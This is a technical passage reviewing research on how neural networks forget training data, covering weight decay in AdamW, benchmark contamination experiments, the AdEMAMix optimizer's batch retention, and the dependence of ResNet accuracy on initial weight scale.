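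In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) found that errors in estimated parameter changes also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient. They compared estimated with actual changes for 100 examples, using a logistic regression trained on MNIST for 5,000 steps. The formulas they tested leave out the product of matrices, so the result is only a reason for caution about the high scores at the start.

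They also use the full product to give a condition for an example's influence to stay finite. The gradient on the example must shrink each time SGD returns to it, and from some step on, α times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H must be below 1. This condition is not sufficient, because α = 0.5 and a constant curvature of −1 satisfy it, but each step then multiplies the difference by 1.5. The proof works only if the later steps are non-expansive, which rules out negative curvature.

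### Weight decay in AdamW

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square in each coordinate, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the loss included a ridge penalty, Adam would rescale the penalty's gradient too, and coordinates with large gradients would decay less. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately:

wₜ = (1 − αₜρ)wₜ₋₁ − αₜuₜ,

where uₜ is the rescaled gradient. Substituting the same formula for wₜ₋₁, then for wₜ₋₂, and so on gives

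w_T = P₀w₀ − Σₜ αₜPₜuₜ,

where Pₜ is the product of the factors 1 − αₖρ over all steps k after t. For small steps, Pₜ is close to exp(−ρ × the sum of the later step sizes). With α = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the memory length is 10,000 steps.

Pₜ depends only on the step sizes and the decay rate, so anyone who knows these two settings can calculate it without access to the model. But it is not a contraction factor. Suppose two runs differ by dₜ after step t and then train on the same data. Their final difference is

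Pₜdₜ − Σₖ αₖPₖ(uₖ − u′ₖ),

where the sum runs over the later steps and u′ₖ is the rescaled gradient in the second run. The first term always fades. The second fades only if the later gradients in the two runs become similar. They may never do so if an early update sent one run into a different basin, even when nothing of that update itself is left in the weights.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) give the same warning and test the connection by experiment. They insert benchmark questions into the training data of language models and compare the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on 10,000 questions left out of the training data.

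When model size and data grew together, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, models answered the inserted questions much more accurately than unseen ones. A model with 1.6 billion parameters answered 52% of the unseen questions correctly, 68% of those inserted four times and 95% of those inserted 144 times.

The effect disappeared with enough further training. In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters was trained on the inserted questions between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. After another 2.5 billion tokens of new text, it was still more accurate on them. After about 12.5 billion, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

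The result depended on using new text. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the loss difference leveled off above zero. Least squares behaves similarly, because training on shared examples shrinks a difference in weights only in the directions that their inputs cover.

When the questions were spread over the whole run, those seen mostly early had the smallest effect, as expected if the model forgets. But questions spaced evenly through training had the largest effect, whereas if influence faded geometrically, questions concentrated near the end would have.

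The experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B started from an existing checkpoint. Inserting each question into the training data four times raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this increase had disappeared. The smaller OLMo-1B had nearly the same forgetting curve when each of its training tokens was matched to 5.9 tokens for OLMo-7B, which is also the ratio of their parameter counts.

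To test the effect of weight decay, Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model at four decay rates. Stronger decay made the model forget much faster. The time scale ranged from about 120 steps at the highest rate to 62,500 steps at a rate of 0.1. At all four rates, the loss difference between inserted and unseen questions fell faster than Pₜ.

For plain SGD with weight decay on a loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies differences by 1 − α(ρ + λ), so they shrink faster than under weight decay alone only if λ is positive. By analogy, the later gradients in this experiment probably helped to erase the difference. Of these measurements, this one is the closest to a measurement of contraction, although it concerns the loss on one kind of text and not the distance between runs.

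The researchers then calculate Pₜ for larger models. Updates from the first 40% of training have practically vanished from the final weights of OLMo-7B, as have those from the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay rate of 0.1. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods. This assumes that large models also forget at least as fast as weight decay shrinks old updates, which the researchers tested only on the small model. They also caution that random strings or personal details may behave differently from benchmark questions.

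Early examples can shape what a model learns next without the model retaining their wording, so the high influence of the earliest data in Pythia-410M is compatible with forgetting. Consistent with this, Bergsma and colleagues found that fully trained models had almost the same loss on early batches as on unseen data. They also found that AdamW's memory length affected the pattern of loss over earlier batches more than the number of tokens per parameter did.

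### Step-size decay and the loss on one batch

Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, measure the third kind of forgetting with a proper control. They train a language model with 110 million parameters on data that exclude one batch. They then resume from various checkpoints, insert the batch once, and compare the model's loss on it with the original run's. With AdamW, the loss on the batch drops sharply after the model trains on it and then rises. When the batch is inserted late in training, more of the reduction in loss remains.

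The model might remember late batches longer because the step size is falling, or because it has by then reached a region where the gradients of different batches interfere less. To separate these explanations, Pagliardini and colleagues held the step size at 0.001 for 247,000 steps after a short warm-up, then decreased it linearly over 50,000 steps. The model retained only batches it saw after the step size had started to fall, no matter how long it had already trained.

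Weight decay alone predicts much of this. The table uses their settings, ρ = 0.1 and a peak step size of 0.001, and assumes that the step size falls to zero.

| Steps before the end | Step size relative to peak | Share left after weight decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
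| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

An update made at the start of the decrease keeps 8% of its size, while one made 100,000 steps earlier keeps almost none of it. Updates made about 22,000 steps before the end make the largest remaining contributions.

The paper's own optimizer, AdEMAMix, adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW. The usual average puts half of its weight on roughly the last six gradients, while the slow one puts half on nearly the last 7,000, so a batch keeps contributing to the updates long after the model has seen it. The loss on that batch falls less sharply at first but keeps falling for thousands of steps, and more of the improvement remains at the end.

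Models that forgot more slowly were also better when data were plentiful. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens reached about the same loss as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. AdEMAMix did not improve the model when training made 320 passes over 1.3 million images. These comparisons don't show that slower forgetting caused the gains, because AdEMAMix's second average of past gradients also changes the optimizer's steps.

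### Dependence on the initial weights

If two runs take the same contracting steps, they should also approach each other from different starting points. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (May 2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues test a weaker version of this. They multiply the random initial weights of ResNet image classifiers by one of 25 factors between 0.1 and 2.5 and check whether test accuracy after training still depends on the factor. The main experiment, on CIFAR-10, covers five optimizers and five batch sizes, with ten random seeds each. Each run lasts 300 epochs and starts with a step size of 0.001.

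With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, the nine-layer ResNet fitted more than 99.5% of its training examples at every scale. But its test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. The spread was 24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 points for ResNet-110, but these deeper networks increasingly failed to fit the training data at large scales.

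More training did not help the nine-layer network, whose spread was practically the same after 5,000 epochs. Other changes helped a great deal, as the spreads in percentage points show.

| Training method | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, ridge penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
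| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

AdamW and Muon, another recent optimizer, had spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points at batch size 128. Momentum halved the spread at batch size 16 but barely changed it at 128. With a standard SGD recipe of step size 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images, the spread fell to 0.0 and accuracy reached 94.2%.

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of time for forgetting. For weight decay, they measure it by ρ times the sum of the step sizes, which also determines P₀. At batch size 128, step size 0.01 and a penalty of 0.001, this product is about 0.94 if one ignores the falling step size, and the spread is still 17.4 points. At a penalty of 0.005, the product is 4.7 and the spread is below one point. By the same rough calculation, weight decay leaves 39% of the initial weights in the first case and 0.9% in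 the second.

For plain SGD, they propose the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. After 5,000 epochs at the small step size, this quantity is only about 0.012, which would explain why waiting did not help. They derive these quantities for simple linear networks and use them as a guide for ResNets, without proof.

Part of the spread may have little to do with memory in the usual sense, because the initial scale of the weights also changes the effective step size. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each unit so that they have a fixed mean and variance within a batch. Multiplying the weights before the normalization by c leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by c, so each step becomes smaller by a factor of c² relative to the weights. At the largest initial scale, the first steps in those layers are therefore about 625 times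 smaller, relative to the weights, than at the smallest.

Two runs with equal accuracy can also have different final weights. The standard recipe removed every visible effect of the initial scale on accuracy, but when Kwok and colleagues trained their ResNet-20 with standard settings, changing one initial weight was enough to make it reach a different low-loss region. Adam and weight decay reduce the dependence on the initial scale, but in Kwok and colleagues' study they increase the sensitivity to small perturbations.

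Weight decay could produce both effects through one mechanism. It shrinks the weights, and in a network with batch normalization, smaller weights make each step larger relative to the weights. Larger relative steps erase the initial scale sooner and can also drive nearby runs apart.
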